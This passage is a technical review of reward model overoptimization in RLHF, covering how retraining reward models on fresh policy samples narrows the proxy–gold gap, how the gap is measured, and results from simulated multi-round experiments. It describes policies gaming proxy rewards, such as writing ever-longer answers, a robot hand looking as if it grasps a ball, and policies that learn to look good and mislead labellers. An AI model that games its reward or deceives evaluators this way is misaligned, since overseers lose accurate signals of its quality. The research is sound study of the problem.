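# How much retraining a reward model on fresh policy samples narrows the gap between proxy and true reward

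## How reward models are retrained between rounds of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its responses. It is useful where people can tell a good response from a bad one but cannot write down a formula for the difference. Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of judgments, fit a second model to predict them, and train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy. The second model is called the proxy reward model because its score stands in for what people would have preferred.

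The reward model is a proxy for true reward and scores some responses too highly, so a policy trained against it for long enough drifts toward those responses. Past some point, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls overoptimization. One remedy is to sample responses from the current policy, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and continue training the policy. How much this helps depends on details of the training loop.

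### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) policy. Developers go beyond demonstrations because annotators often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

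The first step is to collect preference pairs. The SFT policy generates several responses to each prompt, and labellers choose between them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The second step fits the reward model. Developers take a language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to the labels:

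P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a labeller prefers y₁. If y₁ scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. This loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one. The formula uses only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, so adding five points to every response's score would not change the loss. The zero point is therefore a convention, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Comparing scores from two reward models requires putting them on a common scale first.

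In the third step, policy optimization, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn a higher score. The quantity it maximizes is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy produces response y, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the SFT policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as it was under the SFT policy loses β points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the SFT policy, or KL distance, in nats. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single mode of response and to keep its outputs from straying too far from those in the reward model's training data.

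The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without an explicit reward model.

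A policy can be trained on its own fresh responses without retraining the reward model on them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward acts on the policy's current responses and not on a fixed dataset. The scores come from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing open reward model, and the recipe involves no new human labels. The reward model scores fresh responses throughout the run but is never trained on them.

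### Why a static reward model becomes less accurate

Developers train a static reward model once, on samples from the starting SFT policy, and never update it. This isn't a problem at the first step of reinforcement learning, because the policy hasn't changed yet. Each later update changes what the policy writes, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs (the responses) changes while the rule that connects inputs to labels (people's preferences) stays the same.

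Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish the reward-model parameters θ₀, which best fit human preferences on the SFT policy's responses, from θ₁, which best fit them on the current policy's responses. If L is the loss on the current policy's responses, then L(θ₀) ≥ L(θ₁) by definition, and in general the two losses are equal only while the policy has not changed from the SFT policy. Static training estimates θ₀, so even unlimited comparisons from the SFT policy would yield θ₀ rather than θ₁.

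The argument also assumes, as Ackermann and colleagues state, that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgment exactly. If one did, it would minimize the loss on every distribution of responses, and with enough data the shift would do no harm. The assumption looks safe for a learned model of human taste. Finite data makes the problem worse, because the SFT policy may almost never produce the kind of response that the trained policy comes to favour, in which case hardly any comparisons include such responses.

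Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a small network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points well around the initial policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward first improved and then got worse. For language models, Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose the longer answer is always the better one among the SFT policy's responses. A reward model can fit those comparisons by scoring length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where extra length helps, and the score keeps going up. Gao and colleagues had observed optimized policies producing very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

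The length example also shows that optimization shifts the policy toward high proxy scores, where the reward model has little training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models were less well calibrated and less robust at higher scores, and attributed this to a lack of data there. An SFT policy seldom writes responses that score that high, so labellers seldom compare two of them.

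The KL penalty partly protects against reward model errors by keeping the policy near the region where the reward model is reliable, but it also keeps the policy from reaching better responses further away. Retraining aims to keep the reward model reliable as the policy changes.

### The iterated procedure

The idea dates from the start of RLHF for large language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave covariate shift as their reason for collecting labels while the policy trained. In the runs that did this, they fitted the reward model before reinforcement learning began, then refitted it 19 times over two million sampled responses, each time with a new final layer and all the labels so far. They scheduled three quarters of the labels remaining after the initial batch for the first half of the run.

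Later projects worked in larger batches. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending labellers a large batch of comparisons and retraining on all the comparisons collected so far. Bai and colleagues ran "iterated online RLHF" on a roughly weekly cycle. They had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policies and added the new comparisons to the old ones. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they gave crowdworkers several snapshots of the policy at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that its steps "can be iterated continuously", but most of its comparisons came from supervised policies. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the most advanced pipelines as having shifted to the iterative form.

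Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the loop out as an algorithm. Its inputs are a set of prompts, the SFT policy π₀ and a base checkpoint from which every reward model starts. Round k then goes as follows:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy, πₖ₋₁.
2. Label each pair. People do this in a real pipeline; in a simulation a much larger "gold" reward model takes their place.
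3. Combine the new pairs with those from earlier rounds into one training set.
4. Train a new proxy reward model on that set, starting from the base checkpoint.
5. Decide what the policy will optimize: the new reward model alone, or some combination of it with its predecessors.
6. Choose the policy's starting point.
7. Train the policy, with the KL penalty, to obtain πₖ.

Round one of this loop is ordinary RLHF with a static reward model, so it also serves as the static baseline. Retraining begins in round two, so an experiment with four rounds contains three retrainings. In step 4, developers retrain by fitting a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint as the previous one, rather than by training the previous one further. They carry over the data from earlier rounds. Bai and colleagues likewise trained new models at each iteration.

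Some covariate shift remains after retraining, because the fresh samples in round k come from πₖ₋₁ and the policy starts changing again in step 7. Retraining after every policy update would remove the lag, but Ackermann and colleagues rule that out as computationally infeasible, and with human labellers it would be even slower. How long to train against one reward model is therefore a compromise. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that training too little wastes information in the preference labels, while training too much leads the policy into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

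### The choices each round forces

Steps 3, 5 and 6 each leave a decision open, and Wolf and colleagues organize their experiments around these decisions.

The first decision is which data to train on. Developers can use only the newest comparisons, which best match the latest policy, but this discards all earlier ones. They can combine the comparisons from all rounds, but the compute needed for training then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Or they can sample from every round and keep the training set at a constant size.

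The simplest reward function is the newest reward model by itself. An ensemble keeps all the reward models so far and gives the policy their mean score or, more cautiously, their lowest score. This requires running k reward models on every response in round k. If the models' weights are instead averaged into a single network, only that network has to be run.

The last choice is which policy to start each round from. Restarting from the SFT policy discards the previous round's optimization along with any undesirable behavior the policy learned, while continuing from the latest policy keeps both. A compromise is to interpolate between the policy's weights at the start and end of the previous round. A mixing parameter η of 1 means continuing from the latest policy, and smaller values move the starting point closer to the earlier weights.

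The choice of starting policy tends to affect which policy the penalty is measured from. The formula above penalizes distance from the SFT policy. Gauthier and colleagues note that practical iterative algorithms can instead penalize distance from the previous round's policy. Ackermann and colleagues do this, arguing that their updated reward model is most accurate near that policy. The penalty then restarts from zero each round, so the policy can move much further from the SFT policy over several rounds. Ackermann and colleagues also reset the optimizer's internal state and PPO's value function (the network that predicts expected reward) whenever they switch reward models.

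### What an experiment has to establish

Some true quality is lost because the static reward model is imperfect, and the basic quantity of interest is recovery, the share of that loss that retraining reverses. A rise in proxy score is not enough to establish recovery, because the proxy score also rises during overoptimization. Measuring recovery requires human judges or a gold reward model in their place.

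Each round of retraining uses part of the label budget, the total number of comparisons a project can pay for, so it matters how quickly the gains shrink from one round to the next. If the first retraining brings most of the benefit, the money for a fifth batch of labels may be better spent elsewhere.

It is harder to tell what else changed between the runs being compared. Wolf and colleagues collect preferences on 1,000 prompts per round, so with concatenated data the first reward model trains on about 1,000 comparisons and the fourth on about 4,000. A better policy in round four might therefore result from fresh samples or just from more labels. If the experimenter also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, the looser constraint could explain the improvement too. A comparison with a static reward model isolates the effect of fresh samples only if the static run has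 the same number of labels, an equally loose KL constraint and the same amount of training.

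## What the proxy–gold gap is and how it is measured

The proxy–gold gap is the amount by which the proxy reward model overrates the current policy's responses. Measuring it requires estimating true quality at many points in a training run. The differences in quality are often small, so each estimate needs many comparisons, and human labels quickly become too expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by simulating the labellers.

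### A simulation in which the true reward is known

The labeller in their simulation is the gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose score is defined as true quality. The policy, in most runs a GPT-3-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, generates pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score is labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except for a few that tested its effect.

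To put all scores on a common scale, Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the SFT policy's average score was zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted preferences best fit a validation set of probabilistic labels.

One prompt in the study asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 responses, the highest-scoring was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a passable answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts vary erratically like this, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

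### The single-round curves

Let d be the square root of the KL distance and R(d) the average gold score at that distance, with the SFT policy at zero. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method of optimization:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimization reduces the gains. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n sampling at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The gold score falls back to the SFT policy's level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling, which is 4 times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it does so at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, or about 7.4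 times the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms, so the formulas describe the data and are not derived from a theory. The reinforcement-learning formula must fail close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The KL distance of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this extended the range from about 6 nats to about 10.

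They also suggest what the two coefficients represent. If the proxy score were the gold score plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise. With normal distributions, each extra proxy point would raise the gold score by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points on average, which is half a point when the variances are equal. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. They link this steady loss to α. They attribute the eventual decline in the gold score, and most of β, to responses drifting outside the reward model's training distribution. They predict that retraining over several rounds reduces only this second loss.

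### What larger reward models and more data do

With 90,000 training comparisons, larger proxies reached higher gold scores. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. On the interpretation above, the benefit of a larger reward model is mainly that it stays more accurate on unfamiliar responses.

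More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no similarly simple rule for the coefficients. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 comparisons improved it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for the missing rule with newer models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak score followed a + b√(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A straight line in log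 M fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of smaller gains as M grows. Growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571).

Under the fitted rule, each extra label adds less gold score as the dataset grows. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much gold score as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new labels.

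The theory behind the rule treats optimization as picking the best of many independent, normally distributed candidates. If σ is the standard deviation of gold scores, K the permitted KL distance and p the chance that a given response suits a given prompt, then

gold gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Once K exceeds that term, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling. The proof assumes that experimenters choose which pairs to compare without knowing their rewards. Retraining breaks this assumption because its pairs come from a policy that earlier labels have improved. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection and policy training to future work, so their rule describes a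 static reward model as its number of labels grows.

### The difference of mean scores, and recovery

The simplest measure of the gap is the mean proxy score minus the mean gold score on the current policy's responses. It captures only the proxy's error in estimating the policy's average quality. In the noise-only case above, this difference widens throughout training while the policy keeps improving. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty produced a larger gap but did not change the gold score at any given KL distance.

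A small gap can mislead as well. Take an invented example, with all scores on one scale and the SFT policy at zero:

| Policy | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static reward model | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Retrained, run A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Retrained, run B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Trained on the gold model itself | – | 1.2 | – | 100% |

The last column uses this formula for recovery:

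recovery = (gold after retraining − gold with the static model) / (gold when training on the gold model − gold with the static model)

With the static reward model, the policy loses 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 points of gold reward. Run A recovers 0.6 of them and run B none, although both runs shrink the gap from 1.8 to 0.1. In run B, the retrained reward model no longer overrates the policy's responses, but the responses are no better than before. Reporting only the gap would make the two runs look equally successful.

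Calculating recovery requires a policy trained directly on the true reward, which is possible in a simulation but not in a project with human labellers. The result also depends on which static score is used. Suppose the static run had peaked at 0.7 before falling to 0.2. A developer who stopped at the peak would have lost only 0.5 points, and run A would then recover 0.1 of them, or 20%. Stopping earlier may therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of retraining.

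### Reading the gold curve

The peak gold score is the highest gold score reached during a run. It shows what a reward model can achieve if training stops at the best point. Finding the peak requires the gold score, which developers don't have in practice. The peak also tends to be overestimated slightly because it is the highest of many noisy measurements.

The fall after the peak is the peak gold score minus the final gold score. It is the most direct measure of overoptimization, and it shows how much gold score a run loses by training past the peak. But the fall can also be small because the policy never improved or because the run ended before the gold score dropped.

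A third option is to compare gold scores at the same KL distance from the SFT policy. Wolf and colleagues do this by sorting the measurements from their runs into KL buckets and averaging the gold score within each. This keeps a retrained run from looking better merely because its policy moved less. However, the result depends heavily on the chosen distance. Retraining may add little before the static run's gold score peaks, but far past the peak the static run may have collapsed, and nearly any alternative will look good by comparison.

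KL distance is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same stage of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. KL works better for comparisons within one method. In their experiments, the 1.2-billion- and 6-billion-parameter policies reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same proxy–gold gap.

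### Pairs and distributions

Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that the proxy and the gold model put in the same order, with 50% as chance. To evaluate retraining, the pairs should come from the current policy. Ranking accuracy ignores errors that don't affect the order. If the proxy scored every current response one point too high, the gap would be 1 and the accuracy 100%, and best-of-n sampling would pick the same responses as it would without the extra point. Ranking accuracy also counts misordering two nearly equal responses as heavily as preferring a terrible response to a good one. And since reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, the pairs can get harder to rank, so accuracy may drop even if the reward model is no worse.

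The gold-judged win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold model prefers the policy's response to a reference response. It needs no common scale, so it is easy to compare across projects that use the same reference. However, it ignores the margin of victory. Against a weak reference, the win rate soon approaches 100%, and later improvements or declines in the policy barely change it.

Wolf and colleagues add a measure that compares whole distributions of scores. Two reward models can agree on average and differ among the highest-scoring responses, and those are the ones that influence policy optimization most. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). First, rescale the proxy scores and the gold scores so that each has mean zero and variance one. Two reward models that differ only in their zero point and unit then count as identical, which is sensible because they rank policies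 identically. Next, take the n rescaled proxy scores p₁, …, pₙ and gold scores g₁, …, gₙ and compute

MMD² = [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(pᵢ, pⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(gᵢ, gⱼ) − (2/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(pᵢ, gⱼ)

The function k measures how close two numbers are. Wolf and colleagues use the squared exponential, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2ℓ²), which is 1 when the numbers are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart, more slowly when the width ℓ is larger. The first two terms are the average closeness within each set of scores, and the third subtracts twice the average closeness between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. Wolf and colleagues compute it on 2,000 unseen prompts after every 300 steps of PPO.

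The formula does not track which response received which score. Suppose three responses have rescaled gold scores of 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and the proxy gives them −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The proxy has ranked them backwards, but the two sets contain the same three numbers, so the MMD is the same as for a perfect proxy. If the rescaling uses the mean and variance of the scores being compared, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount also gets the same MMD as a perfect one. A low MMD is therefore weak evidence of an accurate proxy unless ranking accuracy or the gold score supports it.

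### The gap in current reward models

The 2022 curves came from GPT-3-era reward models that output a single number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests a newer kind, in which a language model reads two responses and writes which one is better. Some of these judges give only the verdict, while "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first.

Raychev and colleagues used creative writing as the task. They trained their gold model, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold model then relabelled other pairs of human-written stories, and those labels were used to train proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies were trained with online DPO. At each step, the current policy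 wrote two stories per prompt, the proxy picked the one it rated better, and DPO updated the policy on that pair. The policy therefore trained on fresh samples throughout, but each proxy stayed fixed and was never trained on the policy's stories.

Raychev and colleagues saved a set of the policy's stories every ten steps and compared the sets with one another to compute Elo ratings, once with the proxy as judge and once with the gold model. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a Thinking judge of the same size, the gold rating peaked at 802.8 at step 320. By step 460 it had fallen to 501.5, while the proxy rating had risen from 1808.3 to 1971.5.

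The two ratings come from separate fits, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted from each other, but a difference within one fit translates into a win rate. The step-460 policy should beat the step-320 policy in about 72% of comparisons according to the proxy ratings, but only about 15% according to the gold ratings. This is one run, and its ratings are noisy (the gold rating moved by 76 points over the last ten steps), but noise of that size is unlikely to explain the 300-point fall in the gold rating between the two policies.

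Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies trained with Thinking judges lost an average of 130 gold points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. With Thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, long before the smaller policies did.

The same experiments suggest that ranking accuracy on a fixed test set may be a poor guide to how well a judge trains a policy. At every size, Thinking judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than verdict-only judges did, yet policies trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak gold score in seven of the eight pairs. Within one Thinking judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The two types of judge also differed in training method, so the comparison doesn't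 show that written reasoning caused the mismatch. Accuracy on the policy's own stories, rather than on human-written pairs, might have predicted the outcome better, but Raychev and colleagues had no reliable measurement of it.

### What a gold model cannot represent

All of these measures treat the gold score as the true reward, but the gold model is also a learned reward model, and an optimized policy can produce text unlike the gold model's training data. The 79% agreement that Raychev and colleagues report was measured on human-written stories and may not hold for what a policy writes after 460 training steps. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare peak-rated stories from the two types of judge, and the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm the advantage seen in the gold scores.

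A gold model also tends to resemble its proxies. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-style models for both, and Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 for both. A mistake that the two models share counts as agreement in the simulation. In the conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues conclude that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model. Aouad and colleagues reduce the resemblance by pairing a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3 proxies.

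Human labellers disagree with one another and with themselves, whereas a gold model always gives the same response the same score. Random inconsistency is easy to simulate. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, and the peak gold score still followed nearly the same curve. Systematic error is harder to simulate. People sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They say the main limitation of their simulation is that it leaves out this mismatch between labels and human intent. The simulation probably overstates how much retraining helps, because the gold model's labels for each fresh batch are correct by definition, whereas a policy that has learned to look good can mislead human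 labellers.

A gold model that scores individual responses or pairs also doesn't measure qualities that appear only across many responses. In one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories at the gold peak opened with the same line. A reader of several of these would notice the repetition immediately, but the gold model compares only two stories at a time.

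## How much true quality four rounds of retraining recover

Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of retraining most directly. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of human labellers and tracked the gold score throughout. When they pooled the data and restarted from the SFT policy each round, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Retraining also prevented a collapse in gold score that the static reward model caused late in training. Most of the improvement came by the third round.

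The experiment doesn't show what percentage of true quality retraining recovers, though. Calculating that would require a policy trained directly on the gold model, which the study did not include, and exact scores, which it does not report. The results appear only in graphs and the text describing them, so the KL distances below are approximate readings.

### The experiment

The prompts come from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating RLHF. Its 52,000 instructions are split into 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, 20,000 for collecting preferences, 20,000 for reinforcement learning and 2,000 for validation. The policy and proxy reward models are built on Pythia, a family of small open language models. The policy has 410 million parameters, and the proxies have 70 million or 160 million. The gold reward model, also from AlpacaFarm, has 7 billion, 100 times as many as the smaller proxy.

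Every round used the same 1,000 prompts, so later rounds added only new responses. Each new proxy trained for five passes over its data. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO, writing responses of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Scoring the policy every 300 steps gave 20 measurements per round.

Wolf and colleagues ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except for one that they ran with only four because of limited compute. The four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on a single Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took about another 18, which helps explain why the models are so small.

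The KL penalty was very weak, so the experiment shows what retraining does when almost nothing else restrains the policy. With β at 0.0001, a policy 200 nats from the SFT policy loses only 0.02 points of reward on average. That is a large divergence for responses of at most 256 tokens. It averages at least 0.78 nats per token, so the trained policy typically gives each token of its responses more than twice the probability that the SFT policy would.

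### The gap after each round

The main results come from the configuration that pools the comparisons from all rounds and, in each round, restarts from the SFT policy and optimizes it against only the newest reward model. In round one, the static baseline, a large gap opened between the proxy and gold scores. In each later round the gap was smaller and the policy reached a higher gold score at a given KL distance, but the improvement from one round to the next shrank.

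The difference is clearest beyond about 200 nats, where the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero. In round four, every retrained variant that restarted from the SFT policy stayed above zero there, whichever comparisons its reward model had trained on. Gao and colleagues set zero at the SFT policy's score, so on their scale a negative score means that the policy is worse than before reinforcement learning began. Wolf and colleagues don't say where their zero lies, so the first-round drop, though clearly severe, may or may not take the policy below its starting point.

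The static and retrained averages at high KL distances also need some care, because they may come from different numbers of seeds. A KL bucket at 250 nats, for example, includes only runs that went that far.

A static reward model doesn't always cause a collapse like this. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against static proxies, with the penalty β set to 0.005. The gold score stopped rising but hardly fell, ending training at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In single runs at other settings, the drop was 0.067 with a looser penalty (0.001) and at most 0.007 with tighter ones (0.01 and 0.05). The two studies used different reward scales and reinforcement learning algorithms, so their β values aren't directly comparable, but Wang and colleagues also attribute the plateau to the penalty.

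Their policies still had a large proxy–gold gap. By step 600, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, depending on the combination of policy and proxy. In one run the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, with the gold score flat from about step 370. The loss was mostly improvement that the policies never made, so retraining would have to raise the plateau to recover it, which is a harder test than preventing a collapse. Part of the advantage that Wolf and colleagues measured beyond 200 nats could probably be obtained with less work, by using a stronger penalty or stopping earlier.

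A small amount of overoptimization remained after round four in every configuration. The distance between the distributions of proxy and gold scores (the maximum mean discrepancy) fell early in each round and then rose again at high KL distances, fastest in round one. Wolf and colleagues place the turning point where the policy's responses come closest to those in the reward model's training data. This fits how the loop works, because the newest comparisons come from the end of the previous round. A policy that restarts from the SFT policy first moves toward them and later moves past them, into responses that no reward model has trained on.

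The evidence for a plateau is weaker than the evidence for an improvement. Wolf and colleagues report that gains diminish after three rounds for most methods, and their conference abstract says that performance gains "plateau". They ran only four rounds, so this claim rests on the fourth adding little. The first two refits of the reward model brought most of the benefit, and the third, in round four, brought much less. Nobody ran a fifth or sixth round to check whether the gains stay small.

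### Which comparisons to train on

Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on preference data pooled from all rounds, on the latest round alone, and on a sample from all rounds equal in size to the latest one. By round four, the pooled set held about 4,000 comparisons and the other two held about 1,000 each. In every case, they optimized the newest reward model and restarted from the SFT policy.

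Pooling produced the highest gold scores, mainly between 50 and 200 nats, but it used four times as many labels as the alternatives. The equal-sized sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. The same ranking had already appeared in round two. Both smaller sets still did much better than round one and avoided its collapse, even though their reward models trained on no more comparisons than the static one.

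Pooling's lead is easy to overstate. According to the paper's introduction, pooling "dramatically outperforms other approaches", but according to the detailed results, the alternatives "do not quite match" it. The stronger wording accompanies a summary graph in which the worst method both samples the data and continues from the latest policy, so it differs from pooling in two ways. When only the data differ, pooling has a consistent but smaller advantage. The sampled set's lead over the latest-only set is even less certain, because the latest-only configuration is the one with four seeds.

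A random sample from several rounds can repeat some prompts and leave out others. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested a version in which every prompt appeared exactly once. It did only slightly better between 100 and 250 nats, so uneven coverage of the prompts doesn't explain why sampling falls short of pooling.

Training the reward model on only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low discrepancy between the proxy and gold score distributions in round four, but gold scores were lower than when comparisons from all rounds were pooled. One possible reason is that a policy restarting from the SFT policy produces responses like those from every earlier round as it trains. A reward model trained only on responses from the end of the previous round then has to score earlier kinds of responses that it wasn't trained on.

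*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which alternates between updating the policy and the reward model, also found that old and new data work best together. The older data were preference pairs from the first policy update, labeled by the original reward model. The newer data compared policies with one another to help the reward model keep up with the changing policy. With only the older data, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 points lower on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of response quality, than with a mixture. With only the newer data, the policy's scores fell less, but the reward model became slightly worse. These results support mixing the data, but they are benchmark scores rather than gold scores, so they don't measure how much of the proxy–gold gap mixing closes.

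### Keeping the old reward models

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining reward models instead of pooling data, by taking the mean or lowest of their scores or by averaging their weights. This helped little with the 70-million-parameter proxies, where all the methods reached similar gold scores up to a KL distance of about 50 nats. Optimizing the mean score gave no significant gain over using the newest reward model alone, and averaging the weights gave different results from averaging the scores only at intermediate KL distances. All the methods still did considerably better than round one.

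Ensembles had looked more promising with a single round of training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) developed the single-round simulation that Wolf and colleagues extended, and found that conservative ways of combining reward models reduced overoptimization. The differences between models are less helpful when an ensemble is built up over several rounds, because each model has trained on a different policy's responses, the oldest only on the SFT policy's. If the policy finds a kind of response that the oldest model overrates by four points and the three newer models score correctly, the mean of the four still overrates it by one point. The policy can then keep exploiting an error that retraining has already fixed in the newest model.

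Optimizing the lowest score would block that exploit only if the models' scores share a zero point. If one model scores everything two points lower than the rest, the lowest score will nearly always be that model's, and the others will have almost no influence. Wolf and colleagues don't say whether or how they aligned the scores before taking the minimum.

Every method did better with the 160-million-parameter proxies, and the ensembles gained the most. By round four, optimizing the ensemble's mean or lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data. Larger reward models may therefore make it possible to keep models instead of data, but a comparison of two very small sizes is weak evidence for this.

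### Where the policy starts each round

Restarting from the SFT policy gave the best results and continuing from the latest policy gave the worst. Between these extremes, Wolf and colleagues tested linear interpolation, which averages two sets of network weights number by number. If sₖ stands for the policy's weights at the start of round k and eₖ for its weights at the end, the next round begins from

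sₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)sₖ + ηeₖ

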